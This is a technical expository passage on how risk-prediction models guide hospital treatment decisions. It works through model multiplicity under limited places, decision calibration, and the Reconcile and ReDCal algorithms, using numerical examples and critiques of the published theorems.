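Suppose 1,000 patients compete for 100 places, which go to those with the highest predictions. Model f1 predicts 0.301 for the first 100 patients and 0.300 for everyone else. Model f2 predicts 0.301 for the second 100 patients and 0.300 for everyone else. The predictions never differ by more than 0.001, but entirely different people get places under each model.

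Whether this is costly again depends on the patients' true probabilities of illness. If everyone's is 0.30, each selection will include about 30 ill patients. If it is 0.9 for the first 100 patients and 0.1 for the second 100, using f1 will put about 90 ill patients in the programme, and using f2 will put in about 10.

The damage is also limited here when predictions are close to the truth. If every prediction is within δ of the true probability p(x), any patient the hospital selects is at most 2δ less likely to be ill than any patient it passes over. With 100 places and δ = 0.01, the hospital will therefore select, on average, at most two fewer ill patients than it would if it knew p(x).

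A limit on places can even prevent the harm that Reconcile does at a fixed threshold. In the example with disease rates of 30% and 90%, the patch raised all of f1's predictions equally and pushed the healthier type's prediction above 1/2. Because an equal increase doesn't change how patients rank, a hospital with places for half of its patients would have selected the sicker type both before and after the patch. A patch that raises only some patients' predictions can still change who gets a place.

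In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) adapt the measure of ambiguity to settings with limited places. They hold the number of places fixed and count the people whose selection would change under at least one nearly equally good model. Without a fixed number of places, ambiguity can be high simply because some models would select more people than others.

For linear models, they also prove a limit on how much two people's predictions can shift relative to each other. The limit is the square root of the total extra squared error the hospital tolerates across everyone in the data, multiplied by the distance between the two people's records (after a standard rescaling of the features). If the tolerated extra error is 0.04 and the records are 0.1 apart, the gap between the two predictions can move by at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A patient who is ahead by 0.03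 therefore stays ahead under every linear model within the tolerated error. If at least as many people are safely ahead of a patient as there are places, none of these models will select him, so the choice among them does not affect his outcome.

*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on the harm reordering can cause. The researchers simulated a care programme with too few places, using artificial data built to resemble the records of a large American hospital. In one version, 250 of 1,000 patients got a place, and the 32% who would have several chronic illnesses the following year counted as qualified. The researchers used four methods to produce many models with nearly the same validation loss. For comparison, they also took a single model, gave three-quarters of the places to the patients with the highest predictions and filled the rest by lottery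 among the patients ranked next.

| How the selections arose | Models | Different selections | Average share of selected patients who qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scores using different features | 1,674 | 502 | 87.3% |
| Neural networks trained on resampled data | 997 | 997 | 87.7% |
| Neural networks with training data in shuffled order | 959 | 75 | 87.7% |
| Neural networks with altered weights | 999 | 54 | 87.7% |
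| One model with a partial lottery | 1 | 1,000 | 86.9% |

With resampled data, almost every model selected a different group of patients, while altered weights produced only 54 different groups, yet the average share of qualified patients was the same. Drawing lots for a quarter of the places lost the programme only about two qualified patients out of 250. The people near the cut-off must have been about equally likely to qualify, so it made little difference which of them the hospital chose.

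These figures are averages, so individual selections may have done better or worse. Jain and colleagues also count every qualified patient equally, so swapping a very sick patient for a moderately sick one makes no difference to their measure.

Differences between models that matter little to the hospital may matter a great deal to a patient. Two randomly chosen selections treated a patient the same way about 95% of the time, and depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients got no place under any of the models. Jain and colleagues point out that many other selections would have included just as many qualified patients. For example, if six of ten applicants are qualified and a model gives four of five places to qualified applicants, 60 possible selections do equally well. But the hospital could identify those 60 only after it knew who had qualified.

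Limited places also make it impractical to consider every possible action separately. There are more than 10^139 ways to choose 100 patients out of 1,000, and the limits on decision loss in Du and colleagues' theorems grow in proportion to the number of actions. When the total payoff is a sum over patients, Globus Harris and colleagues avoid this problem by checking the predictions only on groups defined by what happens to each patient, such as everyone who gets a place.

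### What the hospital can find out

Some of these conditions are easy to check. The hospital can count the straddling patients by running both models on the same records, and it needs only the rate of disease among those patients to find out which model has the lower loss. Suppose the straddling patients are 2% of all patients, f2 recommends treatment for all of them and f1 for none, and 30% of them turn out to be ill. If each mistake has a loss of 1, treating them has an average loss of 0.7 and not treating them has an average loss of 0.3. Using f2 instead of f1 therefore raises the hospital's overall loss by 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008.

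Rare disasters make even this comparison difficult. If the true probability of disaster is 0.005 in each of 200 straddling cases, there is a 37% chance that none ends in disaster. The precaution would then look like a waste of money, although the expected loss without it is 50 per case.

The conditions that limit regret are harder to check because they depend on p(x) for individual records. The two rain worlds have a medical counterpart. In one population, every patient's true probability of illness is 0.5. In the other, it is 0 for half of the patients and 1 for the rest, but nobody knows which patients are in which half. A model that predicts 0.49 for everyone has the same Brier score (0.2501) and the same decision loss (0.5) in both populations. Its regret is zero in the first, because no action would do better, and 0.5 in the second, because someone who knew p(x) would never make a mistake.

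The same data are therefore compatible with an excess Brier score of either 0.0001 or 0.2501. The margin condition has the same weakness because it also concerns the true probabilities. A new blood test might show that the second population consists of two very different groups, but failing to find such a test doesn't prove that the patients are all alike.

The hospital can measure the average outcome in any large enough group, including the patients for whom a model recommends treatment and those for whom it doesn't. Since the hospital can't know p(x), it can instead check whether the model is calibrated on groups like these.

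## What calibration adds to agreement

A hospital that follows a model splits its patients into those it treats and those it doesn't. In each group it can compare the average prediction with the share of patients who turn out to be ill. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) call a model decision calibrated when these two numbers match in every such group.

In practice they match only roughly, so Du and colleagues allow a tolerance β. For each action a, they require

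|E[(y − f(x)) × 1(the model recommends a)]| ≤ β,

where y is the outcome. The last factor is 1 for patients in that action group and 0 for everyone else, so an error counts in proportion to the size of the group. Suppose a model recommends treatment for 10% of patients and predicts 0.70 for them on average, but only 60% of them are ill. The error is then 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01.

### A model that forecasts its own loss

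Suppose the threshold is 1/2 and each mistake has a loss of 1. A hospital that trusts the model expects a loss of 1 − f(x) for each patient it treats and f(x) for each patient it doesn't. The actual losses are 1 − y and y, so they differ from the expected losses by f(x) − y for treated patients and y − f(x) for untreated patients. Decision calibration limits the size of the sum of these differences in each group to β, so the average loss predicted by the model is within 2β of the actual average. If β is 0.01 and the predicted average loss is 0.15, the actual average loss is between 0.13 and 0.17.

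Zhao and colleagues call this accurate loss estimation. It matters because a hospital often learns the outcomes late, or never learns them because it can't follow up all of its patients.

Decision calibration also limits how much the hospital can gain by reversing a recommendation for a whole group. Everyone in the treated group has a prediction above 1/2, so the group's actual rate of disease can't be far below 1/2, and leaving the whole group untreated would lower the loss by at most 2β. Zhao and colleagues call this kind of guarantee "no regret". They compare the hospital with someone who uses the same predictions differently, not with someone who knows p(x), so a model can satisfy their condition and still have high regret in the sense used so far.

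### Repairing the two-type example

After Reconcile, both models in the two-type example predict 0.50 on average, which matches the rate of disease in the whole population. But they predict 0.55 for the healthy type, whose rate is 0, and 0.45 for the sick type, whose rate is 1, so the hospital treats the healthy patients and not the sick ones. Each type makes up half of the population, so the error weighted by population share is 0.275 for each type. Each model predicts a loss of 0.45, but the actual loss is 1, which is the largest gap that this error allows.

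Du and colleagues give a simple procedure for making a model decision-calibrated. It finds the action group with the largest error and patches the model's predictions for that group. The patch may change some recommendations, so the procedure then sorts the patients into action groups again. It repeats these steps until no error exceeds β.

| | Healthy type | Sick type | Whom the hospital treats | Brier score | Decision loss |
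|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Reconcile | 0.55 | 0.45 | Healthy type | 0.3025 | 1 |
| Patch 1: treated group, −0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | Nobody | 0.1513 | 1/2 |
| Patch 2: everyone, +0.275 | 0.275 | 0.725 | Sick type | 0.0756 | 0 |
| Patch 3: untreated group, −0.275 | 0 | 0.725 | Sick type | 0.0378 | 0 |
| Patch 4: treated group, +0.275 | 0 | 1 | Sick type | 0 | 0 |

The two groups have equal errors at the start. If the procedure patches the untreated group first, it reaches the same predictions after two patches. By then the hospital makes no mistakes, but the model still forecasts a loss of 0.275, which the last two patches correct.

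The procedure must stop for the same reason that Reconcile must. A patch of size Δ on a share μ of patients lowers the Brier score by μΔ², which is at least (μΔ)², and μΔ is the error that exceeded β. Each patch therefore lowers the score by more than β².

Patching by action group, as decision calibration does, would begin with the same harmful step that Reconcile took. The original f1 predicted 0.45 and 0.35, so the hospital treated nobody and the whole population was one action group. Decision calibration would therefore raise every prediction by 0.10, which doubles the loss. It would then check the new action groups and find that nobody in the treated group is ill, whereas Reconcile stops because the models agree.

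### What the two conditions guarantee together

If two models nearly agree and both are decision calibrated, their decision losses must be close. The threshold is again 1/2, and each mistake has a loss of 1.

For a patient with prediction f(x), the model forecasts a loss equal to the smaller of f(x) and 1 − f(x). When a prediction changes by ε, the forecast loss changes by at most ε, even if the prediction crosses the threshold of 1/2, where both actions have the same forecast loss. The forecast loss always lies between 0 and 1/2, so the two models' forecast losses differ by at most 1/2 for the exempt patients, whose two predictions can differ by any amount. On average, the two models' forecast losses therefore differ by at most ε + η/2.

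Each model's actual loss is within 2β of its own forecast. Adding this for both models gives

difference in decision loss ≤ ε + η/2 + 4β.

With ε = η = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the losses differ by at most 0.019. This bound comes from an elementary calculation, not a published theorem. When the two mistakes have losses of t and 1 − t, the same steps bound the difference by max(t, 1 − t)ε + t(1 − t)η + 2β.

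Near-agreement alone allowed a difference of 1 in the example where nobody was ill and the models predicted 0.49 and 0.51. Neither model is decision calibrated, because that would require about half of each model's patients to be ill.

Errors about other patients can't hide such a failure in both models. Suppose the models put some healthy patients on opposite sides of the treatment threshold, and f1 leaves them untreated with a prediction of 0.49. f1 can still be calibrated on its untreated group if its predictions for the other patients in that group are too low. But f2 treats these healthy patients, so its untreated group contains only the others. Its predictions for them are close to f1's, so they are also too low, and f2 fails the calibration check.

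Unlike the bounds on regret, this limit contains only quantities the hospital can measure. The hospital finds β by counting outcomes in each action group. With 10,000 patients and a Brier score of at most 0.25, the standard error of each measured group error is at most 0.005, however many different predictions the model makes.

### Equal losses that are too high

The limit applies to the difference between the losses, so the losses themselves can still be large. If both models predict 0.5 for everyone in the two-type population, they agree exactly and are perfectly calibrated. The hospital then treats nobody and has a loss of 1/2, as the models predicted, even though a loss of 0 was possible.

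Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model that predicts the average rate for everyone is always decision calibrated. So they also require a model to be sharp, which they measure by squared error, and they prove that their patching procedure raises that error by at most a small allowance for sampling error.

Lower squared error doesn't guarantee better decisions, however. In the earlier example with disease rates of 30% and 90%, Reconcile lowered both models' Brier scores but led the hospital to treat everyone, which doubled its loss to 0.4. The average prediction in this single action group is 0.60, and 60% of the patients are ill. The updated models are therefore perfectly decision calibrated for this hospital and predict its loss correctly, so patching by action group after Reconcile would not change them.

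Calibrating the models before running Reconcile would have helped. The original f1 predicted 0.44 for type A, whom the hospital didn't treat, and 0.54 for type B, whom it did. Patching these two groups separately corrects the predictions to the true rates of 0.30 and 0.90 and keeps the loss at 0.2. Patching f2 this way gives the same result, so the models would have agreed without Reconcile. Once a patch has merged the types into one action group, checking that group's average can't separate them again.

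Zhao and colleagues prove that if a model is decision calibrated, replacing all the predictions in each action group with their average changes no action and produces a model that is calibrated in the ordinary sense. The result explains why this check is so weak for a single decision. In this example, the harmful model is as good for the hospital as a constant forecast of 0.60.

Two calibrated models can also be informative about different things. In a 2024 post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman imagines two models that forecast the same two quantities. One predicts the first perfectly and gives no information about the second, and the other does the reverse. Both are equally well calibrated, and which is more useful depends on the decision.

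### Calibrated models that recommend different actions

Neither agreement nor calibration guarantees the other. In Theorem B.2, Du and colleagues construct two decision-calibrated models that recommend different actions for many patients. In a version with exact numbers, the threshold is 1/2 and each mistake has a loss of 1.

| Group | Share of patients | True probability | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
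| 1 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With f1, the hospital treats groups 3 and 4, where 90% of patients are ill, as predicted. It leaves groups 1 and 2 untreated, and their rate of disease is (0.4 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90)/0.5 = 0.26, also as predicted. The same holds for f2 with groups 2 and 3 swapped. Both models are also calibrated in Dawid's plain sense, because 26% of the patients with a prediction of 0.26 are ill, as are 90% of those with a prediction of 0.90.

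Both models have a decision loss of 0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.18, while the best possible loss is 0.10. Yet their recommended actions differ for groups 2 and 3, which make up 20% of the population. In the general theorem, these groups can make up any share below one half.

Du and colleagues give the low prediction as β/4 − 2ηβ + 2η, where η is the share of group 2 and β/2 is the true probability in group 1. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.2, this equals 0.21. The first term must be β/2 for the averages to match exactly, as the proof claims, and the prediction is then 0.26. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem. With a prediction of 0.21, the error in the untreated group is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, well within the tolerance of 0.2.

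The hospital can use the disagreement to identify group 2, which neither model can separate from the rest by itself. These are the patients to whom f1 gives 0.26 and f2 gives 0.90. Since 90% of them are ill, f1's prediction for them is too low. Reconcile would raise f1 to 0.90 for these patients and then do the same for f2 in group 3. Both models would then lead to the best action for everyone, and the loss would fall to 0.10.

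However, they would no longer be decision calibrated. Only group 1 would remain untreated, with a prediction of 0.26 and a rate of 0.10, so the models would forecast a loss of 0.164. Here, Reconcile adds information, and decision calibration would then correct the forecast. In the two-type example, decision calibration instead undoes the harm that Reconcile did. Both examples support combining the two methods, as ReDCal does.

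### When the decision is not known in advance

So far we have assumed that the hospital knows its threshold. Zhao and colleagues focus on a company that sells one model to many hospitals with different treatments and losses. They require decision calibration for every loss function with a given number of actions.

For a yes-or-no outcome and two actions, the model's average prediction must then match the actual rate both above and below every threshold. The model in the 30% and 90% example fails this requirement. A hospital with a threshold of 0.6 treats only type B patients, for whom the model predicts 0.65 but the actual rate is 0.90. If the match must be exact, the requirement is equivalent to ordinary calibration, because moving the threshold past one prediction at a time isolates the patients who received that prediction.

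With more than two outcomes, plain calibration needs far more data than decision calibration. If a model gives probabilities for seven skin diseases in steps of 0.1, there are 8,008 possible predictions, and plain calibration needs enough patients with each. The required data grow exponentially with the number of diseases. Zhao and colleagues show that for decision calibration, covering all losses with a fixed number of actions, the required data grow only polynomially. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient when there are many classes. Zhao and colleagues get around this in practice by replacing the sharp boundaries between actions with smooth ones, which lets them search for the worst error by gradient descent.

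**Omnipredictors.** Another approach compares the model with a class of simpler rules, such as decision trees of limited depth. An omnipredictor is a single model that serves a chosen family of losses. For each loss, the user applies a simple transformation to the predictions and does almost as well as the best rule in the class for that loss. Hullman explains that such models come from multicalibration, which means calibration within every group that the rules in the class can define, including overlapping groups. Among patients with similar predictions, no rule in the class can then give the hospital much information beyond the model's predictions.

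In the two-type population, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated in the ordinary sense but may not be multicalibrated. It fails if the class contains a rule that picks out the sick type, because everyone in that group is ill. Without such a rule the forecast can pass, so the strength of the guarantee depends on which rules the class contains. The original result also covers convex losses that don't change too steeply. Hullman doubts that hospitals can easily achieve multicalibration, which seems to need a lot of data, and notes that most of the work is theoretical.

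*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that a forecaster who optimises a single score, such as the Brier score, can't guarantee low regret for every user. Regret here is how much more a user loses by following the forecasts than by following the best fixed prediction. A U-calibration error of zero means that no user, whatever their loss function, would have done better by ignoring the forecasts and always taking the same action.

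Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, point out that a miscalibrated forecaster can have zero U-calibration error. Suppose it never rains on days with a forecast of 1/4 and always rains on days with a forecast of 3/4. Nobody would do better with a constant forecast, so the U-calibration error is zero, but someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 0.2 would carry one on every dry day.

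Hu and Wu therefore use a stricter comparison, which measures how much a decision-maker who trusts the predictions would gain if each prediction were replaced with the actual rate among the cases that received it. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such gain over all decisions whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes it as the payoff a decision-maker loses by trusting a miscalibrated model.

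The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which is the average absolute difference between a prediction and the rate among the cases that received it. Hu and Wu show that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 ECE.

For two actions, the upper limit follows from the argument that gave regret ≤ 2 E|f(x) − p(x)|, with p(x) replaced by the rate among patients who received the same prediction. An ECE of 0.2 is compatible with a CDL anywhere from 0.04 to 0.4, so the ECE can greatly overstate the loss from miscalibration.

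Applying these measures to four cases, with a threshold of 1/2 and a loss of 1 for each mistake, shows how differently they behave:

| Case | Predictions | Actual rates | ECE | Largest action-group error | Gain from one fixed action | Gain from recalibrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types after Reconcile | 0.55, 0.45 | 0, 1 | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 30% and 90% after Reconcile | 0.55, 0.65 | 0.30, 0.90 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
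| Hu and Wu's umbrella example | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant forecast, half ill | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each prediction in a pair applies to half of the cases. In the umbrella example, the forecasts are wrong by 0.2 but always on the correct side of the threshold, so correcting them changes no decision. At other thresholds, correcting them would give a positive gain, so the forecaster's CDL isn't zero. The constant forecast passes every test in the table, but in the two-type population it leads to a loss of 1/2 that better information would avoid.

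Hu and Wu also study a forecaster who must issue a prediction each day while an opponent chooses the outcomes. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can keep the ECE at 1/2 or more by choosing a dry day whenever the forecast is above 1/2 and a rainy day otherwise. A forecaster who randomises can do much better. Hu and Wu give a method whose expected CDL after T days shrinks in proportion to (log T)/√T, faster than any method can reduce the ECE against such an opponent. Forecasts can therefore become safe for every decision-maker before they become well calibrated by the usual measure.

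### Measuring the loss from miscalibration

A hospital can't estimate the CDL from a finite sample. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, using a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Every patient in a sample has a different prediction, so with hindsight someone could replace each prediction with that patient's outcome. This lowers the squared error by at least (1/3)² = 1/9 per patient. The measured CDL is therefore at least 1/9 however large the sample, even though the model has no calibration error.

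They conclude that when the decisions are unknown, no measure can both limit the loss of everyone who acts on the exact predictions and fall to zero on large samples from calibrated models. A known decision threshold avoids the problem because it leaves only two groups to check.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) limits which corrections count. If the corrected predictions must keep the original order, the largest gain is at most twice the largest share-weighted error over any range of predictions. Gopalan and colleagues credit this bound to Rossellini and colleagues. In the 30% and 90% example, the largest such error is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so the gain can be at most 0.25, which is close to the actual gain of 0.2 at a threshold of 1/2. If every correction that changes gradually with the prediction is allowed, the gain is impossible to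 estimate from any finite sample.

Gopalan and colleagues' results also support a common repair called isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never goes down from predictions to outcomes. They prove that the repaired model does nearly as well as the best order-preserving correction for every proper scoring rule at once, so a data scientist doesn't need to know the hospital's threshold to make the repair.

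But preserving the order can leave a large, avoidable loss. In the two-type example, the sick type has the lower prediction after Reconcile. The best order-preserving correction gives both types 0.5 and leaves a loss of 1/2, whereas patching by action group reverses the order and brings the loss to 0. Bairaktari and colleagues object to the restriction for a similar reason, but under- and overconfidence are a poor example of what it overlooks, since changing 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.8 corrects underconfidence without changing the order.

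Bairaktari and colleagues prefer to change how the decision-maker uses the predictions. If the hospital rounds each prediction down to a coarse grid, many patients share each value, and the hospital can measure their rate. With T patients and about T^(1/3) grid steps, the measurement error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, 1,000 patients would give about 10 steps and an error of around 0.1, and a million patients would give 100 steps and an error of around 0.01. Their measure uses softer rounding, and its error shrinks at nearly the best possible rate.

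The guarantee applies only if the hospital acts on the rounded predictions. With steps of 0.1, a prediction of 0.59 rounds down to 0.5, so a hospital with a threshold of 1/2 wouldn't treat that patient.

### Choosing a threshold for a miscalibrated model

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) examines whether someone who knows the size of a model's calibration error can do better than treat its predictions as if they were calibrated. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, show that the hospital should sometimes move its threshold to account for this error.

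Suppose the treatment threshold is t = 0.05, so that a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless treatment, and a patient has a predicted risk of 0.04. If the hospital knows only that the true rate of illness among patients with this prediction is within 0.08 of 0.04, the rate can be anywhere from 0 to 0.12. Treating these patients raises the expected loss by at most 0.05, which happens if none of them is ill. Not treating them raises it by at most 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07, which happens if 12% of them are ill. To minimize the worst-case increase, the hospital should treat them even though their predicted risk is below the threshold.

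The asymmetry arises because a risk can't be below zero. If c is the largest possible error for any prediction, Rothblum and Yona's rule is:

- for t up to c/2, treat everyone;
- for t between c/2 and c, treat when the prediction exceeds 2t − c;
- for t between c and 1 − c, keep the ordinary threshold;
- above 1 − c, apply the same adjustment in the other direction, until for t above 1 − c/2 the hospital treats nobody.

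In the example, c = 0.08 lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.02. The rule does not help a hospital with a threshold of 1/2, which should keep that threshold for any c below 1/2.

If the hospital has only a limit on the ECE, the rule becomes much more cautious. With t = 0.05, an ECE of up to 0.05 changes nothing, but at about 0.053 the hospital should treat practically everyone. An average error of 0.053 could mean that 5.3% of patients have a predicted risk of zero but are all ill. Missing them would produce a loss of 0.053 × 0.95, or about 0.05, the same as treating an entire population of healthy people.

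Miscalibration is most harmful at extreme thresholds. Suppose a model predicts 1 for everyone and 95% are ill. At a threshold of 0.99, a needless treatment does 99 times as much harm as a needed one does good. A hospital that followed the model would treat everyone, with an average benefit of 0.95 and an average harm of 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 per patient, so it would do better to treat nobody. Omnipredictors also have weaker guarantees when losses are steep, and Rothblum and Yona take cases like this as evidence that some weakening is unavoidable.

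The rule was tested on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, of whom 23% died within six months. The logistic regression was well calibrated overall, and adjusting the threshold by its actual expected calibration error brought a small gain. Adjusting by the largest error in any group of predictions often made decisions worse, because that error came from a few high-risk patients and the rule then overrode useful predictions for low-risk ones. The adjustment helped more when the model was trained on little data, while a large allowance for error did harm when there was more training data.

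The adjusted threshold helped most clearly in patients who had suffered from a lack of oxygen, which the model didn't use as an input. The model was poorly calibrated for these patients, and at some thresholds, using it was worse than either treating everyone or treating no one. With an allowance of 0.2 for the ECE, the adjusted threshold practically removed this harm. But with an allowance that large, the hospital would treat practically everyone when t is below about 0.17 and no one when t is above about 0.83. At those thresholds, the harm disappears because the hospital has almost stopped using the model.

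## Reconciling models on actions

Reconcile compares predictions, so it does not account for which patches will change a treatment. ReDCal, an algorithm by Du and colleagues, instead patches two models on patients for whom they recommend different actions, and it stops when no large group of such patients is left.

To run ReDCal, the hospital needs a list of loss functions, one for each decision based on the predictions. Suppose the list has one loss function, with a threshold of 1/2 and a loss of 1 for each mistake. If a model gives a patient probability f(x), its forecast losses for treating and not treating her differ by |2f(x) − 1|. ReDCal ignores a disagreement unless this difference exceeds a margin α for at least one of the two models.

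### ReDCal, round by round

The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. For each pair of different actions, find the patients for whom f1 recommends one and f2 the other, and for whom at least one model forecasts a loss difference above α. If every such group makes up less than a share η of the population, stop.
2. Take the largest group. For each model, compare the average loss difference it forecasts between the two actions with the difference in the data, and pick the model that is further off.
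3. Patch that model by shifting its predictions for the group so that their average matches the observed rate.
4. Decision-calibrate the patched model within the group, up to a tolerance β. Then return to step 1.

If the group is large, the hospital can always correct at least one of the models. One model forecasts a lower loss from treating these patients and the other forecasts a lower loss from not treating them, so their forecasts of the difference in loss are more than α apart. At least one of those forecasts must therefore differ from the data by α/2 or more.

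Step 3 is the kind of patch that Reconcile makes, and on its own it can do the same kind of harm. In this invented example, two types of patient are equally common, and f1 predicts 0.40 for everyone. The models disagree about all patients, because f2 recommends treating everyone and f1 recommends treating nobody. The overall rate of disease is 45%, which is closer to f1's average than to f2's, so ReDCal patches f2:

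| | Type A | Type B | Whom the hospital treats | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0 | 0.90 | Type B | 0.05 |
| f2 before | 0.80 | 0.60 | Everyone | 0.55 |
| f2 after step 3 | 0.55 | 0.35 | Type A | 0.95 |
| f2 after step 4 | 0 | 0.90 | Type B | 0.05 |

Step 3 lowers f2's predictions by 0.25, which leaves half of the patients above the threshold. Step 4 checks this half, whom f2 now recommends treating. None of them is ill, while 90% of the others are. A few more patches bring both predictions to the true rates. In the next round, f1 and f2 disagree only about type B patients, and ReDCal raises f1's prediction for those patients to 0.90.

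### The two-type example again

In the two-type example of Theorem 2.7, Reconcile doubled f1's loss. ReDCal with α = 0.05 behaves differently. Initially, f1 recommends treating nobody and f2 treating the healthy type, so they disagree only about that type. Both forecast a loss difference of 0.10 for these patients, which is above α.

None of the healthy type is ill, so leaving them untreated is better by 1. The forecast from f1 is that it is better by 0.10, an error of 0.90. The forecast from f2 is that it is worse by 0.10, an error of 1.10. ReDCal therefore patches f2:

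| | Healthy type | Sick type | Whom the hospital treats | Brier score | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1, unchanged | 0.45 | 0.35 | Nobody | 0.3125 | 1/2 |
| f2 before | 0.55 | 0.45 | Healthy type | 0.3025 | 1 |
| f2 after | 0 | 0.45 | Nobody | 0.1513 | 1/2 |

The new predictions for the group are exact, so step 4 changes nothing and ReDCal stops after one round. Both models now have a loss of 1/2, which is better than the loss of 1 that Reconcile left them with. But their predictions for the healthy type are now 0.45 and 0, further apart than at the start. A loss of 0 was possible, but ReDCal never examined the sick type, because both models recommended the same wrong action for it.

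Du and colleagues' main result, Theorem 3.3, guarantees only that ReDCal makes the models nearly agree on actions. Their conclusion also says that ReDCal updates the models until they nearly agree on predictions and the losses are close to optimal, but this run shows that both of these claims can fail.

The remaining difference in predictions matters to anyone who uses a different threshold. A second hospital that treats patients with predictions above 0.4 would treat only the healthy type if it used f1 and only the sick type if it used f2, so the two models lead to opposite decisions for every patient.

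The first hospital could also still use that difference as evidence. If it now ran Reconcile on the two models with ε = 0.05, three more patches would bring f1 to 0.225 and 0.775 and f2 to 0.275 and 0.725. Both models would then lead to the right action for everyone. This result isn't guaranteed in general, since running the same algorithm first did harm.

ReDCal reaches the lowest possible loss in the four-group example, where two decision-calibrated models disagreed about a fifth of the patients. f1 predicts that leaving group 2 untreated is better by 0.48, but in the data, treating this group is better by 0.80. ReDCal therefore patches f1 on group 2 and f2 on group 3, as Reconcile would, and both models' losses fall from 0.18 to 0.10.

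The models now forecast too high a loss, as they did after Reconcile. Step 4 doesn't correct this, because it calibrates only within the disputed group. A hospital that wants to forecast its losses accurately has to decision-calibrate both models on the whole population afterwards.

### What Theorem 3.3 guarantees

The theorem makes four promises for d outcomes and A actions, where B1 and B2 are the Brier scores at the start:

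- ReDCal stops after at most 4d(B1 + B2)/(α²η) rounds.
- Each round lowers the patched model's Brier score by at least α²η/(4d).
- Each round raises the patched model's decision loss by at most β√d·A.
- At the end, every group from step 1 makes up less than a share η of the population.

In their 2024 preprint, Du and colleagues treat "ill" and "not ill" as separate outcomes, so the hospital has d = 2 and the Brier scores double. In terms of the ordinary scores, the limit on rounds is 16(B1 + B2)/(ηα²), which is Reconcile's limit with α in place of ε. With scores of 0.2 each and α = η = 0.05, the limit is 51,200 rounds. As with Reconcile, real runs can be far shorter.

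The third promise depends on step 4. After a round, the disputed patients can be grouped by their new recommendation. Suppose one group's recommendation has changed from b to a. Because the patched model now recommends a, it must forecast that a is at least as good as b for each patient in the group. Decision calibration limits the error in the group's average prediction, weighted by the group's share of the population, to β. Summed over d outcomes, this error can change the forecast difference between a and b by at most β√d. The switch from b to a therefore raises the average loss by at most β√d, and there are at most A such groups.

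Because the limit on rounds doesn't depend on β, the hospital can keep the total rise below any level by choosing a small enough β. To keep it below α over 51,200 rounds, β would have to be about 0.0000003. Du and colleagues also show that a small enough β prevents any rise in a given round if the old action was not the best single action for the disputed group.

A tolerance that small is hard to check on real patients. The finite-sample version, Theorem 3.5, requires fresh data that neither model was trained on. Each patch depends on the data, so the sample has to give accurate estimates for every model that ReDCal might have produced at any step. The hospital therefore needs more patients if α, β or η is smaller or if there are more outcomes. Extra actions or loss functions directly increase only a logarithmic term.

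However, the theorem's formula appears to understate the number of patients needed when β is small. In the formula, this number grows in proportion to 1/β as β shrinks, but solving the inequalities in the proof of the loss guarantee gives 1/β⁴. Halving β would then require about 16 times as many patients.

### Several decisions with one model

Theorem 3.3 extends the guarantee about losses to every loss function on the list, but the proof doesn't support this. It assumes that all disputed patients had the same recommendation before the patch. That is true for the loss function that defined the group but may be false for the others.

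The promise can fail with only two loss functions. Suppose two hospitals share the models, and one hospital has a threshold of 0.5 and the other a threshold of 0.8. A hospital with threshold t has a loss of t from a needless treatment and 1 − t from a missed case. The two types are equally common, and α = 0.02.

| | Type A | Type B | Loss at t = 0.5 | Loss at t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
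| f1 before | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| f2 before | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| f1 after | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| f2 after | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

At a threshold of 0.5 the models disagree about everyone, so the largest group is the whole population. The overall rate is 0.60, and f2 is further from it than f1, so ReDCal lowers f2 by 0.20. Now f2 recommends treating everyone at the first hospital and nobody at the second. At each hospital the whole population forms one action group, in which the average prediction matches the rate, so Step 4 finds no error. The next round only raises f1 to 0.60.

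Before the patch, the second hospital had the lowest possible loss with f2, because it treated type B and not type A. The patch made its loss six times as high. Theorem 3.3 implies that the loss should hardly have risen, because β can be as small as we like in this example.

The hospitals could avoid the problem by also calibrating f2 on the groups formed by its old recommendations. At the threshold of 0.8, those recommendations separate type A from type B, so the check would show that f2's new predictions are wrong for both. Adding a third loss function with a threshold of 0.6 would work here too, because 0.6 lies between the new predictions of 0.55 and 0.65.

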